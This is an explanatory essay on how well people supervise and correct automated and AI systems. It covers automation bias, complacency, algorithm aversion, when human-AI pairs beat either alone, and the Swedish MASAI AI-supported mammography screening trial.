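Organisations can also insert test cases. Airport security software, for example, adds images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags and tells screeners whether they spotted them. This makes targets less rare and gives people feedback that real work seldom provides. It can also give people more reason to check. Suppose the company in the invoice example plants an error in one invoice in 100, and a clerk who misses one has to spend an hour on retraining. The planted errors add 0.01 × 0.8 × 60, or about 0.5 minutes, to the value of each check. This raises the total from 0.8 to about 1.3 minutes, so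 checking now saves the clerk time overall.

This remedy assumes that the planted errors look like real ones. If clerks learn to recognise the planted errors, they will catch those and still miss the software's mistakes. People in the gauge experiment who met seven failures in every ten minutes did not clearly do better than people who met two, which is another reason for caution. Variation in reliability did help, so planting errors in irregular bursts may work better than planting them at a steady rate, though the experiment did not test this.

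Another possibility is to return control to the person from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), a computer simulation of how operators learn, reproduces both the basic complacency effect and the effect of returning control. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, again with 24 people, one task switched between manual and automatic control every ten minutes. Performance did not suffer when people took the task back, but they did not watch it especially closely while it was automated. When asked afterwards, they reported half of the small irregularities in automated steering and only a quarter of those in fuel management. They may have seen some of the others and forgotten them.

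All of these measures still rely on a person to supervise. Cabrall and colleagues found that fewer than 5 per cent of the studies in their literature survey recommended avoiding the supervisory role, whereas around 70 per cent or more recommended designs that support the supervisor's thinking or make better use of the surroundings. These figures don't show which approach works. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* comes closer to avoiding supervision. The best policy it found for the fact-checking task was to let the AI decide alone when it was confident, and to give people the uncertain cases along with its prediction. People then concentrate on cases where errors are common enough to find. But nobody checks the cases in which the AI is confident and wrong, which an organisation can accept more easily for a fact-checking queue than for a car.

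## Following wrong advice: automation bias and its opposite

The second of the five conditions requires the person to judge the case better than the machine and to act on that judgement. People fail it by accepting advice they had good reason to reject, which is automation bias, and by rejecting advice that would have helped.

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong recommendation even though other available information contradicts it. For example, a pilot may shut down a healthy engine because a display reports a fire. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no warning, even though other information shows that they should. For example, a pilot may let the aircraft drift from its altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter clearly shows the drift.

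### What counts as automation bias

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) define automation bias as following a machine despite available evidence against it. On their account, a pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction with nothing to contradict it has made a mistake but shown no bias. They call the bias weak when people follow the machine without consulting evidence within easy reach, and strong when they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Better checking would cure the weak form, which is close to complacency, but not the strong form.

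It is hard to tell which form a given error takes. A person can look at a contradicting gauge without taking it in, and their later account may be wrong. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, airline pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

Following advice that turns out to be wrong can also be sensible. Suppose software sorts scans into normal and abnormal and is right 95 per cent of the time, a radiologist is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The software is right and the radiologist wrong in 19 per cent of scans (0.95 × 0.20), and the reverse is true in 4 per cent (0.05 × 0.80), so the software is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. A radiologist who knows nothing else about the scan should follow the software whenever they disagree, and will then replace a correct answer with a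 wrong one in 4 per cent of scans. An experimenter who looked only at those scans would conclude that the radiologist was strongly biased towards the software.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments and found that researchers most often measure automation bias by how often people agree with incorrect recommendations. That measure can't separate bias from justified trust unless we also know what other evidence people had and how good it was.

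Anchoring, another related bias, is the tendency to favour whichever answer a person meets first, whatever its source. Experimenters can separate it from automation bias by presenting the same advice as coming from a machine or from a human. When Gaube and other researchers did this in 2021 with 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians, both groups tended to follow the advice whichever label it had. The radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as worse but still relied on it. So some of what looks like automation bias in medicine is probably a tendency to follow advice in general. But Klingbeil and co-authors, whose study is also in Romeo and Conti's review, found that the 319 players of a financial game relied more on advice labelled as AI, even when it contradicted other information they had.

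### Students, pilots and a fallible aid

An experiment published in 1999 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick largely rules out justified trust as an explanation. They had 80 students perform a basic flight simulation that involved following a target with a joystick, watching four gauges, and pressing a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that the gauges and map were always right.

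According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with an automated aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3 per cent of them. When the aid gave a false instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. That figure has no baseline, because students without the aid had no instructions to follow. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Students there missed an average of 2.44 events out of six with the aid and 0.18 without it, and those with the aid followed an average of 3.92 false instructions out of six. Only one student followed none, and 23 per cent followed all six.

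The aid still helped overall. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students with the aid gave 83 right responses on average, against 72 for students without it, or about 11 fewer errors. On the 12 events where the aid failed, they made about 6 more errors. Over all 100 events they scored about 89 against 84. But if an error on one of those 12 events does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary event, the students without the aid did better. In a cockpit it could easily do more harm than that, if the aid happens to fail on the dangerous events.

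The students also underestimated the aid's reliability. They guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent, so too much faith in its reliability can't explain their errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, but they reported this feeling after the task and may have been explaining their own performance.

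Students working for course credit have little at stake, so results from pilots are stronger evidence. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a display showed a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. In an earlier simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 75 per cent of pilots using an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine on its advice, compared with 25 per cent of those using a paper one.

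### Physicians and wrong suggestions

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and co-authors had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is, with a grade that an AI had supposedly suggested. Romeo and Conti give the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
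| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column does not show how well these radiologists read without help, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of good suggestions with the harm of bad ones, in unknown proportions. Even so, very experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. A 2018 experiment by Bond and co-authors found a similar pattern with heart traces. Incorrect automated diagnoses reduced accuracy from about 85 to 42 per cent among 15 cardiology fellows, and from 86 to 27 per cent among 15 other physicians.

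Two clinical experiments from 2025 also suggest that experience protects against following wrong advice. Kim and co-authors had nine radiologists look for brain aneurysms with the help of software. Its false alarms affected the radiologists' diagnoses, but the most experienced readers remained the most accurate and stable. Küper and co-authors found that, among 223 dermatologists classifying skin lesions, those with more experience relied more on their own judgment. Dermatologists inclined to trust technology in general tended to trust this system more and, as a result, to over-rely on it.

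Experience seems to help mostly with recognising a bad suggestion, and may do little when the machine fails to flag a problem. In the mammogram study, less experienced readers more often accepted a grade that was too high, but readers at all levels of experience made about the same number of omission errors. Jovchevski and colleagues note that experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omissions than inexperienced ones.

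All four clinical experiments tested software that classifies images or heart traces. A physician who consults a language model gets a written argument along with the answer and can question it, so these error rates may not apply to language models.

### Ignoring a machine that is right

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called the opposite failure "disuse". It occurs when people don't use a machine's help because they trust it less than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Riley saw false alarms as a common cause.

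When faults are rare, even a good alarm is usually wrong. Suppose there is a fault at one check in 1,000, and an alarm catches 99 per cent of faults but also goes off at 2 per cent of checks when there is no fault. Over 100,000 checks, it will sound for 99 of the 100 faults and give 1,998 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 21 is real. An operator who dismisses every alarm will be right about 20 times out of 21 and will seldom see the harm in it, though the harm may be large. If investigating an alarm takes five minutes and a missed fault wastes 1,000 minutes, those five minutes save about 47 on average. A designer could make the alarm less sensitive to cut false alarms to 0.1 per cent of checks, so that about half of all alarms were real, but it would usually miss more faults.

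Berkeley Dietvorst and co-authors documented in 2015 that people also turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and called this algorithm aversion. As Jovchevski and colleagues summarise the research, people then discount, avoid or override the algorithm's advice even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. Some loss of trust is reasonable, since an error is evidence about how reliable the algorithm is. But if an algorithm has been right in 90 of 100 cases and gets the next one wrong, its record falls only from 90 to 89 per cent. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time on the same cases has no reason to stop using it, unless the error is so odd that it reveals a fault nobody had suspected, because then the old record is no longer a good guide.

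People can come to rely on an AI system too much or too little depending on whether they see its strengths or its weaknesses first. In a study of 116 people by Nourani and co-authors (2022), those who saw the system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated the system, and a bad first impression could leave lasting distrust in people who knew the subject well. Knowledge of AI also affects reliance. In an aircraft-identification task with 9,000 people, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that those who knew least about AI tended to avoid its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most struck the best balance.

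The same person can follow some advice too readily and wrongly ignore other advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people to decide on teachers' contracts with the help of an algorithm's score. They found no general deference to the algorithm, but people were more inclined to end the contract of a low-scoring teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than one with a Dutch-sounding name and a similar score. Someone who accepts advice when it matches a prejudice and ignores it otherwise adds bias to the decision instead of correcting the algorithm's errors.

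### Trust that fits the machine

Both failures fall short of calibrated trust, which Romeo and Conti define as trust in line with what the system can do. They say that people rely on a system appropriately when they use it where it is right and not where it is wrong. Appropriate reliance is much more demanding than calibrated trust, because a person can know a system's average reliability exactly without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

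Following a machine only as often as it is right is a mistake. Suppose a program answers yes-or-no questions with 75 per cent accuracy, and a user who can't judge the answers follows it in a random three-quarters of cases and reverses it in the rest. The user will be right 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), compared with 75 per cent for accepting every answer. To do better than 75 per cent, the user needs evidence about the particular case, such as a gauge reading or a patient's history, and some idea of how reliable that evidence is.

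This may be why feedback about trust has so little effect. Tatasciore and Loft (2025) gave people managing simulated uncrewed vehicles feedback meant to calibrate their trust, but it did not help them recognise wrong recommendations.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

The 35 studies Romeo and Conti reviewed had 19,774 participants in total, but nearly half of them were in the single experiment on identifying aircraft. The search terms required a mention of automation bias, over-reliance or cognitive bias, so the review would tend to miss experiments on AI advice that did not set out to study bias. The review is poor evidence of how common automation bias is, though it is good evidence that the bias occurs in many fields. Three of the studies, including one of 124 police officers, found no automation bias and concluded that people mainly accept advice that agrees with what they already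 think.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, tried to explain why studies disagree about automation bias by looking at who took part. Nine of the studies they surveyed found the bias and four did not. In all four that did not, the participants had expertise in the field and did tasks that fitted their work. Of the studies that found the bias, five used crowd workers, who are paid to do small online jobs, on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal will reoffend. In two others, the participants had expertise but the task was unlike their work. Three with suitable experts and realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. These groups add up to ten, so the survey seems to have counted one study twice. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that many participants had no incentive to review the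 advice properly.

That is plausible, but the survey can't establish it. The studies that found bias also tended to involve predictions about the future, which are harder to check, and the experts differed from the crowd workers in knowledge as well as motivation. The radiologists, cardiology fellows and pilots were experts doing tasks close to their jobs, and wrong advice still misled many of them.

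Laboratory experiments could also understate the bias. Half of the single automated diagnoses in the heart-trace experiment were wrong, a far higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate, and people who meet errors that often have good reason to stay alert. Errors are rarer in ordinary work, and the experiments on monitoring suggest that rare errors are harder to catch. Unmotivated participants probably make the bias look worse than it is at work and frequent errors probably make it look milder, but no one knows which effect is larger. The 65 per cent from the flight simulation, like any similar figure, is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often professionals follow bad advice. Comparisons between conditions, such as a paper checklist and an automated one, are more likely to hold in ordinary work.

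The problem also occurs outside experiments. During the 2003 Iraq War, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, investigators found that operators had accepted the system's threat classifications even though they had noticed that some displays were wrong. But a crew that may be under attack has very little time to check anything, and Jovchevski and colleagues themselves exclude errors made under an unreasonable workload.

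### Testing the remedies

If people merely become more sceptical, they will reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. A remedy therefore has to help them reject bad advice without causing them to discard much good advice.

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they have a poor record. Rezazade Mehrizi and co-authors (2023) gave 92 radiologists heatmaps marking the parts of a mammogram that had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but tended to increase over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists focused on the marked areas and neglected the rest. Other studies in Romeo and Conti's review found that complicated explanations overloaded people, that very simple ones were especially misleading when the advice was wrong, and that combining several types did not help people spot errors.

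More encouragingly, Vasconcelos et al. (2023) found in a maze-solving experiment with 731 people that explanations can reduce over-reliance under some conditions. They reason that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against its benefit, so an explanation that is easy to use is most valuable when the task is hard. This fits the earlier calculation about when a check is worth the effort. An explanation that lets the user test the answer quickly reduces the effort of checking, but one that only makes answers sound more convincing will make wrong answers sound more convincing too.

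Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. Buçinca and co-authors (2021) tested this with 199 people choosing ingredient substitutes. They also tested two other ways of slowing people down, delaying the advice and showing it only on request. Compared with simple explanations, these measures significantly reduced over-reliance when the AI was wrong, and people did about equally well when it was right. But people liked the measures less and trusted the system less. Results in medicine are more mixed. Cabitza and co-authors (2023) found that showing AI advice first improved the accuracy of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists but made wrong advice more influential. When the physicians decided first, some stuck to their own answer despite contrary advice, and others trusted the AI too much after it confirmed their answer.

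Deciding first can only help people who know enough to make a judgement. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how well people can check an AI system that knows more than they do. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered first on their own, doing barely better than chance, and then discussed each question with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They knew the model was right most of the time. Its own answer was correct for exactly three of each person's four questions. After the discussions, participants were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the model.

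Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion. This made them defer to the model less. They typically multiplied the odds they gave to its preferred answer by about three, compared with about five for the others. They were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but this finding was exploratory, and their overall gain in accuracy was not significantly larger than the others'. Many of the people who recognised a wrong answer had got the model to contradict itself, a method that will work less well with newer models that contradict themselves less often.

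In the second experiment, which gave people much more time and better tools, 106 freelancers each answered 48 such questions over several weeks. They read an answer by GPT-4, again right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half of them also got a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. The list did not help, as 73 per cent of their answers were right, against 74 per cent without it. More worryingly, both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, and a bonus of $15 per correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, including true claims that did not settle the question. The bonus's failure to prevent this is some evidence that poor motivation is not the main cause of the bias,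 although these participants, unlike a working physician, had no expertise to draw on.

Telling people that they are accountable has little effect either. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but that finding came from a later analysis, and such pilots may be more careful in general. In a 2023 experiment on choosing job candidates, Kupfer and co-authors likewise found that stressing responsibility did not significantly change how thoroughly the 93 participants checked an AI's recommendations. Warning participants that the AI could make mistakes did lead them to check more.

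Teaching people about automation bias has reduced errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice, but not errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the aid fails to report. In another experiment in the NASA report, 144 students used the aid in the flight simulation, either alone or in pairs. Those who had learned about both kinds of error and how to prevent them followed 2.59 of six false instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one. A second person in the cockpit did not help either. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern for training in a paper comparing crews with individuals. This is probably because a trained student can treat each instruction as a reminder to look at the gauges, but gets no reminder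 when the aid stays silent.

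## When a person and a machine together judge better than either alone

A reviewer who notices errors and resists bad advice can still make a system worse by overturning correct answers. The test of whether the reviewer helps is complementarity, meaning that person and machine together outperform the better of the two alone. If a person classifies 80 per cent of cases correctly and a machine 90 per cent, the pair must get more than 90 per cent right.

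Researchers also report two weaker results that are easy to mistake for complementarity. In the first, the person does better with the machine than without it; in this example, a score of 81 per cent is enough. In the second, the pair beats the average of its members, which is 85 per cent. A pair that scores 87 per cent does both, yet the organisation would make fewer errors by letting the machine decide alone. Improving on the unaided person is still useful where a person must decide anyway, for example because the law requires it, but it does not show whether the person makes up for the machine's failures.

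### When overriding helps

Suppose a machine is right with probability a. A person reviews every answer, corrects a share r of the machine's errors, and wrongly overturns a share w of its correct answers. Their joint accuracy is then

a + (1 − a)r − aw

The middle term is what the reviewer gains and the last term is what the reviewer loses. Overriding raises accuracy only if the gain is larger, which means that

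r/w > a/(1 − a)

To improve on the machine's accuracy, a reviewer must be more likely to overturn a wrong answer than a right one, by a factor greater than the odds that the machine is right. If the machine is right nine times in ten, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 per cent of a machine's errors (r) and overturns 5 per cent of its correct answers (w), so that r/w is 8. The reviewer raises accuracy from 70 to 78.5 per cent if the machine is right 70 per cent of the time, but lowers it from 90 to 89.5 per cent if the machine is right 90 per cent of the time. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 40 of the better machine's 100 errors but spoils 45 of its 900 correct answers. The reviewer stops improving accuracy once the machine is right about 89 per cent of the time. If the machine is right 99 per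 cent of the time, r must exceed 99 times w, so a reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of the errors must overturn no more than about 4 in every 1,000 correct answers.

This calculation uses invented rates. In a real system, r and w would probably change as the machine improved. A better machine's remaining errors may be the hard ones, which would lower r, and reviewers may overrule it less often, which would lower both. The two rates also tend to move together within each reviewer, because a reviewer who overrides on the slightest doubt catches more errors and spoils more correct answers. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical therefore may not improve the ratio of r to w. The online participants in the last section ended up slightly less accurate than the model they were questioning, so they must have introduced more errors than they corrected.

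The conclusion can change if some errors do more harm than others. With the 99 per cent machine, the same reviewer corrects 4 errors in 1,000 cases and introduces about 50. The review is still worthwhile if each corrected error would have done more than about 12 times as much harm as each new one. A luggage screener who opens some harmless bags but occasionally finds a weapon that the software missed easily meets this standard. The screener may not meet it if they also wave through bags that the software rightly flagged.

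Joint judgment can also look worse once errors are weighted by the harm they do. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment in which participants used AI predictions of whether a patient was heading for a medical emergency. More accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When the predictions were most wrong, performance collapsed, even when the data shown to explain a prediction did not support it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* argues that average performance hides this pattern, since many small gains can outweigh a few catastrophic losses. A hospital would need to know how the pair performs on the machine's worst cases as well as its typical ones.

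### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest attempt to find out how often complementarity occurs. It pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. The search began with 5,126 papers, and most were excluded mainly because each experiment had to report the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many studies leave out the AI's performance alone, so readers can't tell whether the person helped.

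Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. A positive value means the pair did better than what it was compared with.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
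| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI help than without it, but the pair did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The average benefit to people may be overestimated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which the aided person beats the unaided one. They found no such signs for the comparison between the pair and the better of the two.

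In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, such as genuine or fake, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The average gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 effects, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks divide more naturally between a person and an AI. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine detail to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

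The largest difference was between cases where the person alone outperformed the AI and cases where the AI alone outperformed the person. In one set of experiments, the same kind of participants used an equally accurate AI on different material. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. On photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the pair 90 per cent. To get from 73 to 90, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own judgement. That fits the override condition, since a more able reviewer will usually have a higher r and a lower w.

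Comparing the pair with "the better of the two" is a somewhat strict test. An organisation often doesn't know beforehand which of the two is better, and an experimenter who picks the higher of two measured averages will sometimes pick one that was higher only by chance. This effect could account for a little of the average loss, but not for the gains where people alone outperformed the machine alone, because a baseline inflated by chance would hide such gains.

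A more serious limit is that results varied between experiments far more than sampling error would produce, so the average predicts little about any particular workplace. Many participants were crowd workers or students. The search for studies ended about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so few of the experiments can have tested large language models. The AI systems available in 2026 are also much better at many tasks. As AI improves, it will outperform unaided humans on more tasks, and pairing did worst on tasks of that kind. The same loss may not occur with newer systems, though, because people may work with them differently.

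Neither showing the AI's confidence nor adding explanations made a significant difference on average, which matches the poor record of explanations described in the last section. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the pooled evidence is mostly about that arrangement. Only three experiments divided the task between the AI and the person in advance. Those pairs did slightly better on average than either alone, but this result rests on four effect sizes and is also compatible with a sizeable loss.

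### Why people lower the accuracy of a good machine

*Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance* (Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues, 2025) examines how people and machines make decisions together. Older research on automation mainly covered cases where the machine is wrong and the person follows it. With a highly reliable machine, the more common problem is that the person disagrees when the machine is right. An article in the psychology magazine In-Mind that draws on this paper, *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, lists baggage screening, face matching, sports betting and detecting fake reviews among the tasks where people aided by a machine did worse than the machine alone. These people usually did better than they would have unaided, so they and their employer could reasonably believe that the arrangement was working.

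The article proposes three causes. Reviewers responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and approving every recommendation feels like neglecting the job. They also underestimate how accurate the machine is, even after seeing its statistics. And they trust people more than machines. The first cause is plausible, but the article gives no experiment that isolates it. The second is consistent with the results from the flight-simulation students, who also underestimated their aid. The evidence for the third is mixed at best, since labeling the advice as an AI's or a human's made little difference in the 2021 experiment with physicians that In-Mind cites.

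In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber had 36 people look for financial fraud, first unaided and then with software that highlighted important sources of information. They told one group of nine that the software was 100 per cent reliable, another that it was 90 per cent reliable and a third that it was 80 per cent reliable, and told the fourth nothing about its reliability. Only those who believed the software was perfect followed it systematically, and the other groups' decisions were less accurate than the software's. The groups were too small to show how the loss of accuracy depends on reliability. But the results suggest that telling people about a 10 per cent error rate can be enough to make them start correcting a machine, even though they don't know which of its outputs are wrong.

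In-Mind's remedies are meant to supply that missing knowledge. The software could show which kinds of case it handles badly, or give its confidence as low, medium or high, because people find percentages hard to use. It could also refer only some cases to a person, as in the fact-checking policy described earlier, and take into account that person's record on similar cases. The meta-analysis's null result for confidence displays is some evidence against the simpler remedies, although few designers may have tested the coarse categories In-Mind recommends. Referring only some cases is more promising because it changes which decisions the person makes. The machine's accuracy, a, is lower on the cases the person sees, so the override condition is easier to meet.

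In-Mind rejects removing people altogether, partly because a machine working alone can never exceed its own accuracy. That is a good reason to look for better ways to combine people and machines, but it doesn't justify keeping a reviewer who measurably lowers accuracy in the meantime, unless the reviewer serves another purpose, such as hearing appeals.

### Different mistakes and different evidence

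A reviewer can correct only the errors they don't also make. If the person and the machine fail on exactly the same cases, the person corrects none of the machine's errors and every override does harm. There is much more room for correction when their errors are independent, meaning that one party's failure on a case doesn't change the probability that the other will fail on it.

In the earlier example, the person is right 80 per cent of the time, the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. On yes-or-no questions, both are right in 72 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 2 per cent. They disagree in the other 26 per cent, where one of them must be right, so a pair that always knew which answer to trust would be right 98 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, the people classifying birds could have reached about 95 per cent accuracy but reached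 90, and those judging hotel reviews could have reached about 88 per cent but reached 69.

However, the machine is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements. Like the radiologist with the scan-sorting software in the last section, a person who knows nothing else should defer to it each time, which leaves the pair no more accurate than the machine's 90 per cent. Independent errors help only if there is some way to tell who is right in a given case. Disagreements can at least identify the cases to check. If a third party examined only those cases and settled 80 per cent of them correctly, overall accuracy would rise to 92.8 per cent, and settling more than about 69 per cent correctly would be enough to improve on the machine alone.

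The other way a person and a machine can judge better together than either alone is through private information, which is evidence that only one of them has, such as an operator's knowledge that a technician has just disconnected a sensor. In medicine, the clinician often has the patient's history while the software has only the image. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested how much such information helps in an experiment where professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays. The experimenters separately varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used.

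The radiologists' assessments improved when they had the patient's history but not, on average, when they had the AI's predictions, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. The predictions helped on some cases and hurt on others. This is surprising because a radiologist with the image, the history and a good prediction has more information than the radiologist or the AI alone, and someone who combined it perfectly could not do worse than either.

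Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' stated probabilities with those of an ideal reasoner and found two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both judgements came largely from the same image. Suppose a radiologist and the AI each start from even odds of disease and arrive at odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence were independent, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94 per cent. If both relied on the same shadow in the image, the AI's prediction would add nothing and the probability would still be 80 per cent. A radiologist who wrongly treats the two as independent becomes too confident when the AI gives a similar prediction.

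They concluded that, unless training or design can correct these errors, a hospital would usually do best to assign each case to either the AI or a radiologist, rather than show the radiologist the AI's prediction. This conclusion depends on how these radiologists used a tool that was new to them. Months of use with feedback might teach them to weigh its predictions better, though in ordinary practice radiologists seldom find out quickly whether they or the AI were right. Giving a case entirely to the AI also means losing the patient's history, the one addition that clearly helped.

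### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening is the best large-scale example of people and machines dividing work well. In many programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. These conditions are very close to those in which Mackworth's watchers began to miss signals.

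The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. According to Lund University, which led the trial, the software scored each mammogram for risk to decide whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study of the same software, reports that in MASAI one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software therefore never cleared a woman without a radiologist reading her mammogram.

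*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the trial's interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that the full trial found 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without, and that radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do with AI support.

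Screening can find more cancers without missing fewer dangerous ones. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without. Newspapers reported this as a 12 per cent reduction, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The data are therefore compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The trial was designed to show only that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a set margin, which it did.

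The counts in Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* make it possible to look more closely at sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found:

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher in the AI group, and specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. But most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, rather than from the 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, 93, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4 per cent. Without AI, many of the extra cancers would probably have been found only after the two years, or never.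 Most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European panel considers a sign of real benefit. Some tumours that would never have done harm also look like this, so longer follow-up is needed to determine how much the women gained.

MASAI compared two ways of using radiologists, standard reading and AI-supported reading. The AI-supported method did at least as well with a little over half the work, which is more than most of the laboratory experiments achieved. The trial did not test complementarity in the strict sense, because no group had its mammograms read by the software alone, but the comparison it made is more useful to a health service short of radiologists.

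The division of work probably explains much of the difference from the chest X-ray experiment. There, the AI gave an assessment of every case and the radiologist had to decide how much to believe it. In MASAI, the software also selected which mammograms a second radiologist would read, without anyone having to agree. The 44 per cent saving implies that about one mammogram in eight got a second reading. In the Norwegian data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Second readers would therefore have spent their time on a small share of the images that contained most of the cancers, where cancer is less rare and a second look is more likely to matter.

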